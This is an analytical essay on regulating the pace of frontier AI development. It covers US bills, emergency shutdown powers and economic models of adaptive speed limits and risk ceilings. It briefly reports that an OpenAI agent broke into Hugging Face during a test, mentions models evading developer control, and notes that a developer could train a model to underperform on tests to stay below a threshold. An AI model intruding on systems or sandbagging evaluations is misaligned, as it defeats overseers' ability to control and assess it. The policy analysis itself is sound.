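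Anthropic's internal rule requires a 14-day wait before any newly trained model that advances the frontier can help build its successor. Work on alignment, security and safety can continue during the wait. A model that finished training on March 1, 2027 could help build its successor from March 15 under this rule, from a date between April 30 and May 30 under Amodei's proposed law, and from December 1 under the nine-month lag.

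Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between capability research and exempt safety work. The line matters because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could serve either purpose. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise. The experiment may still show what Anthropic loses by waiting and what researchers learn about a model in the meantime, though a two-week wait is a poor guide to a three-month one.

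The other parts of the plan are mostly contingent. Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine it for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, rather than cap compute. This is an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky proposed, but Amodei suggests no specific thresholds and would leave an agency to set them.

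Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a fixed rule, a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". The ban would contain no schedule or waiting period that an agency could relax. But a summary of the bill, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Models already do so in parts of mathematics and programming, so a court would have to decide how many other abilities count, and someone would have to verify whether a system has them.

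### Three federal bills

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three have the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who has to prove what, and when.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, on July 23. It grew out of a 269-page draft. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Trahan's office, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms. The act's basic duties are fixed. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, frontier developers would have to disclose information about their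 models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent verification organisations review their work.

The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

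Some supporters back the bill partly because of that flexibility. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A coalition of advocacy groups disagrees. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), it calls for the government, not the companies, to set mandatory standards.

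Freedman is right that a detailed rule would soon be out of date, as the drift of the compute thresholds shows. But competition does not by itself make verifiers strict, because a company can choose the verifier most likely to approve its models. If the harm has never happened, there will also be little real-world record by which to judge a verifier. A government standard, even one that has to be revised every year, at least gives all verifiers the same test.

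Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to obtain a license before releasing an advanced model. The duty to apply is fixed, but the decision on each model depends on its evaluation. Licensing puts the burden of proof mainly on the developer, whereas a power to stop an imminent catastrophe puts it on the government. If nobody can establish how dangerous a model is, MONITOR would tend to keep it off the market, while the July version of FRONTIER would tend to allow its release.

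However, requiring a licence to release a model does little to slow development, because a company could keep an unapproved model in its own laboratory and use it to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act would also apply at that earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

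| Bill | Fixed duties | Trigger | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents, accept outside review | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Whether to suspend or restrict development |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | The planned release of an advanced model | Whether to approve it |
| SAFE AI Act | Submit models to government testing and meet its standards | Planned internal or public use; serious danger | What the standards are, which models to block, whether to limit growth |

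Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This clause makes SAFE the first of the bills to deal directly with pacing. However, development would not slow unless CAISI used this power, and companies cannot know in advance whether it will set a limit or what the limit will be.

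A limit on growth is also hard to check over short periods. Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points in either direction. If two successive models both have such a margin, and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of about 5 points. If CAISI allowed 15 points of growth a year, an inspector could usefully compare two models a year apart, but the allowance for a single quarter would be 3.75 points, less than that 5-point margin. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce over short periods, although better methods would gradually weaken them.

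The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability is contingent on harm that has actually happened, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Amodei would keep the existing rule that a company pays when it has failed to take reasonable care. Under either rule, no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability is weakest against the largest catastrophes.

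Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer will by then need only about a fifteenth as much computation to reach the same capability. For the first year and a half, the law would also depend mostly on the secretary's discretion, because the secretary could stop a model before there was any standard for judging it.

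None of the bills is close to passing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a filibuster or a veto. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

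### Powers to stop a model in an emergency

Emergency powers are a popular response to uncertainty because they don't require legislators to decide in advance how dangerous AI is. The November recommendations of California Governor Newsom's panel include mandatory outside audits, which would be a fixed duty, and a power to shut systems down, which officials could use if a danger appeared. All three federal bills, in their current form, would leave stronger state laws in place, so California could adopt a shutdown power even if Congress passed one of the bills first.

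The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, has a trigger that can miss the event that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a reported incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

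Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It applies only to systems offered to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue condition can also exclude a dangerous new model, because a new model has earned nothing in the previous year. The testing and revenue conditions are easy to verify, but they don't measure danger.

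Anthropic has proposed a much narrower emergency power. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

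Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The draft's use of the word "imminent" supports this criticism. A model with a 2 percent chance per month of causing a global catastrophe would have twice the risk allowed by the AI Futures Project's ceiling, but a judge might well decide that a catastrophe with such a low monthly probability is not imminent.

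Still, Anthropic had reason to fear an unlimited power. In June, the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft is weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But he notes that those are the powers a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Requiring the government to convince a judge is a sensible protection against such abuse. The high standard of proof is much harder to defend, and Congress could require a judge's approval without it. For example, it could let the secretary stop a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension.

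### Regulatory capture and missing mechanisms

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes its regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it too expensive for new competitors to enter. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly complained that the largest laboratories can afford large legal teams and would write rules that keep others out. Freedom Bunker also reports his objection that Amodei's many proposals for controlling AI include none for controlling the officials who could shut it down.

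Amodei's plan partly answers the first objection, because only frontier companies would have to pay for audits and wait 90 days. Small firms would be exempt, though the rules could still discourage them from growing into frontier developers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for either.

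The October draft is better evidence for Sacks's charge. Its emergency power was narrow, it would have overridden certain state laws, including California's, and it would have let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. About six weeks later, Amodei argued publicly that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may ask for less in private than he does in public. The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will show which explanation is right.

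A second common objection is that slowing American companies would let Chinese ones overtake them. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, and he would protect the lead with stricter controls on chip exports and better security against theft. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. Their argument seems plausible for Chinese companies that mostly follow American ones, but less so for a company that has nearly caught up.

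In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht objects that calls for pacing leave its mechanisms undefined. This is true of the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act and of much of Amodei's plan, which has no capability thresholds and no test for what counts as a much more capable model. The exact numbers can reasonably be left to an agency, because nobody knows the right ones yet and an agency can correct a bad number faster than Congress can. The same reasoning does not justify leaving open what to measure. A company can prepare for a limit on an index score before the exact limit is set, but it can do little to prepare if the limit might apply to test scores, chips or research staff. The AI Futures Project does better, because each of its first three options specifies a quantity that an auditor could start recording now.

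### A requirement that starts at 205 points

A smaller proposal would require developers to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on a capability index. The trigger and the requirement are both fixed in advance, and only the start date can vary. Officials do not decide when the rule takes effect, so they cannot delay it under pressure from companies, though Congress could still repeal it.

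The start date would depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. Suppose the index is Epoch AI's, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. If the best score rose from there by 15 points a year, it would reach 205 and trigger the requirement in the spring of 2029. At 30 points a year, the requirement would begin in the summer of 2027. The safeguard would rightly start sooner if progress were faster. But the uncertainty around Gemini 3 Pro's score spans almost 7 points, or about five and a half months of progress at the slower rate, so companies could argue for a long time about whether a model had reached 205. Legislators would also have to specify a version of the index, since Epoch AI can revise the scale.

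The number 205 also has no known connection to danger. If models become able to help with a biological weapon at 180, the rule will require nothing at that point. And the sudden jump in requirements at 205 gives a developer a strong reason to keep its best model at 204, or to train it to do slightly worse on the tests.

A sliding scale like the one Skladany proposes would reduce that incentive. The requirement could start at zero at 155 points and rise by half a percentage point of compute for each point on the index, reaching 25 percent at 205. A seven-point error in the score would then change a company's obligation by 3.5 percent of its compute. Under the original rule, the same error could change it by the full 25 percent.

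## A limit that moves with the evidence: models of learning about danger

A requirement that starts at 205 index points responds only to how capable AI models have become. Regulators will also learn how dangerous a given capability is, partly because people use the models and partly because time passes. Economists have built several models of how a limit should respond to this learning, and whether it can be better to fix the limit for a while and ignore new evidence.

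Fixing the limit for a while is one reading of the *precautionary principle*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". The principle calls for measures against a possible harm even before anyone has proved the harm is real. One reason for it is the history of asbestos, which people kept using until there was proof that it causes lung disease, too late for many of them. In practice, the principle often leads to a law that bans or restricts an activity for a set period. For example, Switzerland voted in 2017 to ban genetically modified crops for four years (Guillouet and Martimort).

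### A tipping point that nobody can see

In Guillouet and Martimort's 2019 model, a decision-maker chooses at every moment how much of a risky activity, x, to allow. The activity yields a benefit of ζx − x²/2, so someone who cares only about the present picks x = ζ. It also adds to a stock, as emissions add to the carbon in the atmosphere. A catastrophe would end the benefits for good. The hazard of a catastrophe is θ₀ until the stock passes a tipping point, when it jumps to θ₁ and stays there.

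The paper's examples are the climate and modified crops. For AI, the stock might be the scale that developers' models have reached, and the tipping point might be the scale at which a model can escape human control.

Commitment is not a problem if the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, or at least notices when the stock passes it. The best plan is then to hold back before the tipping point and switch to ζ afterwards, when restraint no longer protects anything, and nobody later wants to depart from that plan. Commitment becomes a problem when the decision-maker cannot tell whether the stock has passed the tipping point and knows only that no catastrophe has happened yet.

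Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, use a simpler version in which this evidence is easy to calculate. The tipping point is either at zero, so that the danger has been there from the start, or at some known higher level. If q is the initial probability of the first case and Δ is the extra hazard, then after t years without a catastrophe the probability is

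q(t) = q e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q e^(−Δt)).

With q = 50 percent and an extra hazard of 10 percent a year, ten quiet years reduce the probability to 27 percent. Suppose a new official then takes over who sees the size of the stock but ignores the ten quiet years. This official starts again from 50 percent and expects an extra hazard of 5 percent a year instead of 2.7. The future then seems less likely to arrive, so the official gives it less weight and allows more of the activity than the original plan did. The planner can foresee this and would like to bind the official. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

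The more pessimistic official is less careful in this model because the hazard jumps only once, and a pessimist thinks that the damage is probably already done. A single jump is a poor assumption for AI, since a developer who has already built a dangerous model can presumably build a more dangerous one. If the hazard kept rising with scale, pessimism would be a reason to slow down, and the inconsistency could go in the opposite direction.

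### Whether to bind the successor

In 2019 Guillouet and Martimort proved that a fixed restriction is never worth imposing in their model, even briefly, although it would stop later officials from departing from the plan. The growing stock helps officials judge how likely it is that the tipping point has been passed, and a fixed level of activity cannot respond to it. Officials do better than a fixed rule even when they use this information imperfectly.

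A year later, Guillouet and Martimort reversed the result in a revised version of the paper. They found that a cap for a fixed period is optimal if officials would otherwise start with high activity and reduce it as the stock grew. This happens when the tipping point is unlikely to be close to the starting point. Early officials then feel safe and move toward the tipping point quickly, and a cap slows them down.

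The 2026 version instead gives a condition on the officials' beliefs. Let p be the probability that each new official assigns to the danger having been there from the start. If p is higher than the planner's q, an early cap raises welfare, provided that the other possible tipping point is very near or very far. If p is lower than q, the planner may prefer a *minimum* level of activity, which few people who invoke the precautionary principle would expect it to require.

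In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), officials err in the opposite direction, acting too cautiously because they cannot observe what their predecessors did. They underestimate how much of the distance to the tipping point earlier officials have used up, so they overestimate their ability to delay it. In a later version, Guillouet and Martimort add that this excess caution has only minor effects on welfare.

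A legislator could find support in these papers for a fixed cap, no cap or even a floor, so I would not base a law on any one of them. But in every version, the best rule uses both the stock and the beliefs that the whole history justifies. Guillouet and Martimort infer that an independent agency with a long memory should need blunt caps less than a government with a high turnover of officials. This is a reason to keep good records of AI training runs, tests and incidents, including tests in which nothing went wrong.

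### The speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a regulator that forgets nothing must deal with a company that may know more than the regulator does and that likes risk more than society does.

The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at first. In each period the company chooses a level l, which can stand for the size of a model or the extent of its use. Higher levels bring society more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. Information comes from *learning by doing*, when the company raises the level, and from *learning by waiting*, when time passes at the same level. Because the level can never go down, learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one. The two can interact, because a side effect may show up only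 after enough use and enough time, or may change how to interpret earlier results at a lower level.

If society's payoff is v, the company's is g(v), where g is an increasing and convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity means the company gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses. For example, it may keep exceptional profits if things go well, or leave others to bear much of the harm if they go badly.

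An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the level in each period. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. The cap can stay the same or rise from one period to the next, and how far it rises depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator finds the right caps by working out what it would do if it ran the company itself with only its own information.

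This is a state-contingent commitment, a rule that sets the cap according to the evidence. Amodei's proposed wait, by contrast, would last at least 60 days however reassuring the evidence was, and the SAFE AI Act would leave any limit on capability growth to CAISI's discretion.

### An example with two years

Suppose a company can release a new model to nobody, to a limited group or to everyone. Society's payoff each year is:

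| Release | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 4 | −2 |
| Full | 10 | −20 |

The regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the model is safe. Attackers need a year to work out how to misuse it, so any danger shows only in the second year, and only if someone is using the model. Nobody can reverse a release, perhaps because the company lets users download the model. Both years count equally.

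A full release at once is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. A limited release, followed by a full one if the model proves safe, is worth 0.7 × (4 + 10) − 0.3 × (2 + 2) = 8.6. If the company waits until the second year to make a limited release and expands it as soon as the model proves safe, the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. The speed limit is therefore a limited release in the first year. In the second year, the limit rises to a full release if the evidence is good and stays where it is if the evidence is bad. It would also stay there if no evidence arrived, since a limited release is then worth 2.2 a year and a full one only 1.

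Suppose the company receives all of the benefits but bears only a quarter of the harm. It expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 from an immediate full release and 9.5 from the gradual plan. Without a limit, it releases the model to everyone immediately, and society gets an expected 2 instead of 8.6.

The company may also know more than the regulator. If its own tests have already shown whether the model is safe, it will not release a dangerous one even to a limited group, because it would lose 0.5 a year. Under the speed limit, society then gets 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 instead of 8.6, even though the regulator never learns what the company knew.

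### Why no other rule guarantees more

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 generalises this. Among all rules that tie payments or prohibitions to the company's path, the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns and whatever appetite for risk it has within the model's bounds.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee more. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator could have directly ordered anything the company does under any rule, and the speed limit is based on the best such order. The maximum guarantee in the example is therefore 8.6.

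The harder part is to show that the speed limit never delivers less. The company can depart from the caps only by going more slowly, and convexity ensures that it never does so when society would rather have it speed up. News bad enough to stop a company that bears a quarter of the harm is more than bad enough for a society that bears all of it to want a stop. More precisely, society's expected gain from the slower path is at least the company's expected gain divided by g′(0), the slope of g just above zero, so society gains whenever the company gains by slowing down. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for the last period and work backwards, because a slower step today also preserves the choice of stopping tomorrow.

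The guarantee lowers society's payoff if the company in the example knows for certain whether its model is safe. In that case, society would do best with no limit, since a safe model would reach everyone a year earlier, and the payoff would be 14 instead of 9.8. The regulator gives up this 4.2 to gain 6.6 in the case where the company knows no more than the regulator does. Someone who trusted companies' private tests would not think this tradeoff worthwhile.

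### Why the regulator would keep the rule

Other rules have the same worst case. Suppose the regulator imposes the same caps but adds a bonus of 3 for a company that makes at least a limited release, and that the bonus costs society nothing. Society still gets at least 8.6. But a company that knows its model is dangerous now goes ahead, because the bonus of 3 outweighs its loss of 1 over the two years. Society then gets only 8.6, when the plain speed limit would have given it 9.8.

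A regulator with such a rule in place would want to abolish the bonus before the company made its choice, because abolishing it can only help. Theorem 2 shows more generally that, with finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that achieves the best worst case. The proof shows that every rule with the best worst case must have the same hard caps and not make it more expensive to go up to the cap than to stop short of it. The remaining alternatives, like the bonus, reward going further. If the regulator flattens their payments, companies with bad news stop earlier and the worst-case guarantee still holds. Repeating this argument from the last period back to the first eliminates every rule except the adaptive speed limit.

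A rule is time consistent here if, after any history, even one the rule was supposed to prevent, the regulator has no alternative that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A rule can fail this test because the company behaves strategically. For example, it might hold back in the hope that an impatient regulator will offer better terms, as shoppers put off a purchase when they expect a sale. A rule can also fail because the regulator learns about the company. A harsh clause meant for reckless companies looks pointless once this one has shown that it isn't reckless. Or the technology may have advanced so far that the regulator no longer wants to do what it announced.

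The speed limit passes because in every period it requires the regulator to do what it would choose anyway. This does not help once customers have rebuilt their work around a dangerous AI model, because the speed limit only forbids the next step and never takes a model off the market. Society's payoff in the theoretical model depends only on the level and whether the technology is good. If a company has built data centres because it expects the cap to rise, keeping the cap where it is will eliminate jobs and lose investors money. The regulator may give in to that kind of pressure, which Theorem 2 does not cover.

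Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to safety research, in which a bad technology can become good over time, but more slowly at higher levels. Suppose researchers in the example have a 50 percent chance of making a dangerous model safe within a year of a limited release, but only a 10 percent chance after a full one. The gradual plan is then worth 10.4 and the immediate full release 2.9, so the gap widens from 6.6 to 7.5. Both theorems still hold, with caps that account for this extra benefit of waiting.

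### Fees, quotas and trial releases

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model in which the regulator learns nothing and, in the main version, time has no separate role. The best guarantee comes from a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far development may go. The company pays the same fee whether it stops early or reaches the quota, so the fee doesn't distort its response to news. A tax on each additional step could make the company stop when society would want it to continue.

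The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. In the two-year example, moving from a limited to a full release for one year brings a gain of 6 if the model is safe and a loss to society of 18 if it is not. Society should want this step only if the probability of safety is above 75 percent. The company bears 4.5 of the 18, so it wants the step if the probability is above 43 percent. Between 43 and 75 percent, the company is optimistic enough to go ahead, but a regulator with the same belief would stop.

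Quiet periods can keep a company in that range for a long time. If disasters are rare and sudden, each month without one makes the company slightly more confident, and it may take the next step with just enough confidence to justify the risk to itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this pattern of learning is the worst case under a tax proportional to development, and that society's losses can then be unlimited. A hard quota limits those losses.

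The quota depends on how much the regulator values money. In the 2024 model, the regulator counts the fee as a gain equal to any other. In a single year of the example, it would therefore permit a full release, because the company would pay up to 5.5 for one and only 2.65 for a limited release. The total is 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 for the full release and 2.2 + 2.65 = 4.85 for the limited one. The limited release is better if a unit of revenue is worth less than about 0.42 units of other benefits. A government should probably not sell permission to take catastrophic risks, and the 2026 model avoids the issue by leaving payments out of society's payoff.

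When the regulator also learns, the best quota changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. The company's stated confidence does not affect it, because a company that was only weakly optimistic would claim the same confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the design to a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can test products under supervision without immediately meeting all the usual rules. More than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

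Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a two-stage rule. The regulator either permits a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it decides whether the company may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm generally fails to produce the best result, because developers disagree with the regulator about the risk and the regulator cannot see what they believe. The two-stage rule does not require the regulator to have this information. The paper's real example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 meant to reveal risks before wider use.

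In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, larger trials are more likely to produce information. A trial with μ users does so with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is below 1. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of revealing anything, and one with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. For some dangers, a trial large enough to be informative may not be very limited. The second stage also depends on withdrawal being possible, a possibility that Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out.

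### What the regulator has to know

The speed limit works whatever the company knows, but it still depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. In the two-year example, the regulator should allow a full release at once if it puts the probability of safety above about 86 percent. Between 33 and 86 percent, it should start with a limited release. Between 17 and 33 percent, it should allow nothing in the first year and a limited release in the second, and below 17 percent it should allow nothing in either year. Two regulators who put the probability at 80 and 90 percent will therefore set different caps. The model does not settle the disagreement about the size of the risk, though the word "robust" might suggest that it does.

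The regulator must also be able to observe the level and enforce the cap. In the papers, the level l can be the number of operations used in training, the reach of a release or the state of research. Some of these are easier to observe than others, and for AI they don't always move together, as the drift of the compute thresholds shows. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to monitor and enforce them.

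The models treat the regulator's evidence as given at each level and date, but much of it comes from the company, which has a reason to report selectively if good news raises the cap. The model also has only one company, so it does not show how to divide a cap among several companies that learn from one another's releases.

### Waiting to legislate

The value of waiting is also a popular argument against AI laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a *real option* from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that can postpone building a factory until it knows the demand for its product has a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts to build. Rinehart argues that legislators have a similar option, and that if they pass a law now, they give up the chance to pass a better one once they know where the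 problems are. He adds that they can wait because the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with the courts and powers such as product recalls.

The argument is correct about options in general, but it treats the law as the irreversible step. An option is valuable because it lets people avoid a step that they cannot take back. If the law is easy to change and the technology is impossible to recall, then a limit on the technology preserves the option and the absence of a law uses it up. The two-year example shows how much depends on this:

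| Policy | Release can be reversed after a year | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No law in the first year | 8 | 2 |
| Cap at a limited release, which can later rise | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Cap at a limited release, which can never rise | 5 | 4.4 |

Rinehart is right when companies can withdraw a dangerous model and legislators cannot correct a bad law, because waiting is then worth 8 and the rigid cap only 5. When nobody can withdraw the model, even the rigid cap beats waiting. The adjustable cap is the best policy in both columns, but if releases are reversible, its advantage over waiting is only 1.2, which a modest cost of writing and administering the law would cancel. I chose the payoffs, so the size of these gaps means little, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers.

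Real AI systems belong in different columns. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic had to do for nearly three weeks in June. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or make researchers forget a training method. Product recalls, which Rinehart mentions, work only for models that a company runs itself. His claim that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks has the same weakness, since detecting a danger helps only if people can still do something about it.

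Laws also differ in how rigid they are. The EU and Colorado both changed their AI laws before the main duties took effect, which suggests that such laws are not very rigid. Austria's ban on nuclear power better supports Rinehart's argument. According to Guillouet and Martimort, it dates from 1978, arguably before greenhouse gases became a strong public concern, and Austria later wrote its refusal of nuclear energy into the constitution. A legislature worried about rigidity could give an AI limit an end date, or state what evidence would trigger a higher limit.

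Companies argue instead that waiting teaches people too little. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to deal properly with the risks is to release products and learn from them. Early work on the economics of irreversibility, in the 1970s, concluded that people should be more careful with irreversible steps when they expect to learn more later, but it assumed that the information would arrive whatever they did. If the irreversible step itself produces the information, as in Altman's argument, that conclusion can be wrong. In the two-year example, too, a first year with a limited release is worth more than one with no release. But a full release in that example provides no more information than a limited one, so the need to learn justifies only the limited release.

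Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, three years without significant harm would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In the tipping-point model, the absence of a catastrophe makes it less likely that developers have already passed the dangerous scale, but gives no assurance about scales they have yet to reach.

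## A monthly cap on risk when safety productivity is unknown

An adaptive speed limit depends on learning over time whether a technology is dangerous. Researchers can also use that time to make later models safer, but nobody knows how quickly. Their speed affects how long development is delayed under a risk ceiling, which Lifland and colleagues consider the best of their four options. A strict ceiling causes a few months of delay if safety research is productive, but if it isn't, the delay may last years while a rival country catches up. A government that announces a ceiling will therefore also want to limit the delay, and Gan works out when it can promise both.

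### Three uses of compute, two kinds of danger

Gan's model describes a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the advance from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts, during which an index of capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure applies to the same advance. Members of the project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for fully automated software engineering.

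In the unregulated case, which Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months and its models speed up their own improvement, so progress over the 18 months is slow at first and very fast at the end. F passes one half only after 15 months.

The danger of losing control has two parts. The *state hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. The *step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A laboratory that spends twice as long on the same advance therefore faces the same step hazard but twice as many months of state hazard, so going slower by itself increases the total danger.

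Delay is worthwhile only if the laboratory learns something in the meantime. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here λ is the hazard per month, h(F) is the state hazard before any safety knowledge, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and Ḟ is how fast capability rises. The hazard halves each time S grows by ln 2, or about 0.69. A model with a hazard of 0.4 a month before any safety knowledge has a hazard of 0.1 a month once S reaches 1.39.

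Knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.086 × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. The unknown is a, the safety productivity, which Gan measures relative to a central value of 1. At that value and the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety research multiplies the safety share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

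### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in this scenario follow the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. Lifland and colleagues offered them "for the sake of example". They include the 18 months, the 75 percent, a risk of about 40 percent under a risk ceiling, three frontier companies, and about a year for China to catch up if American development stopped.

Gan sets the overall level of hazard to match the 75 percent, and the central productivity to match the 40 percent. To do this, Gan models the ceiling as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual and compute does not grow. A year of research adds 1.03 to S and multiplies later hazard by 0.356, which reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

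The central productivity therefore depends on one round number. It would be about 30 percent lower if Lifland and colleagues had written 50 percent instead of 40.

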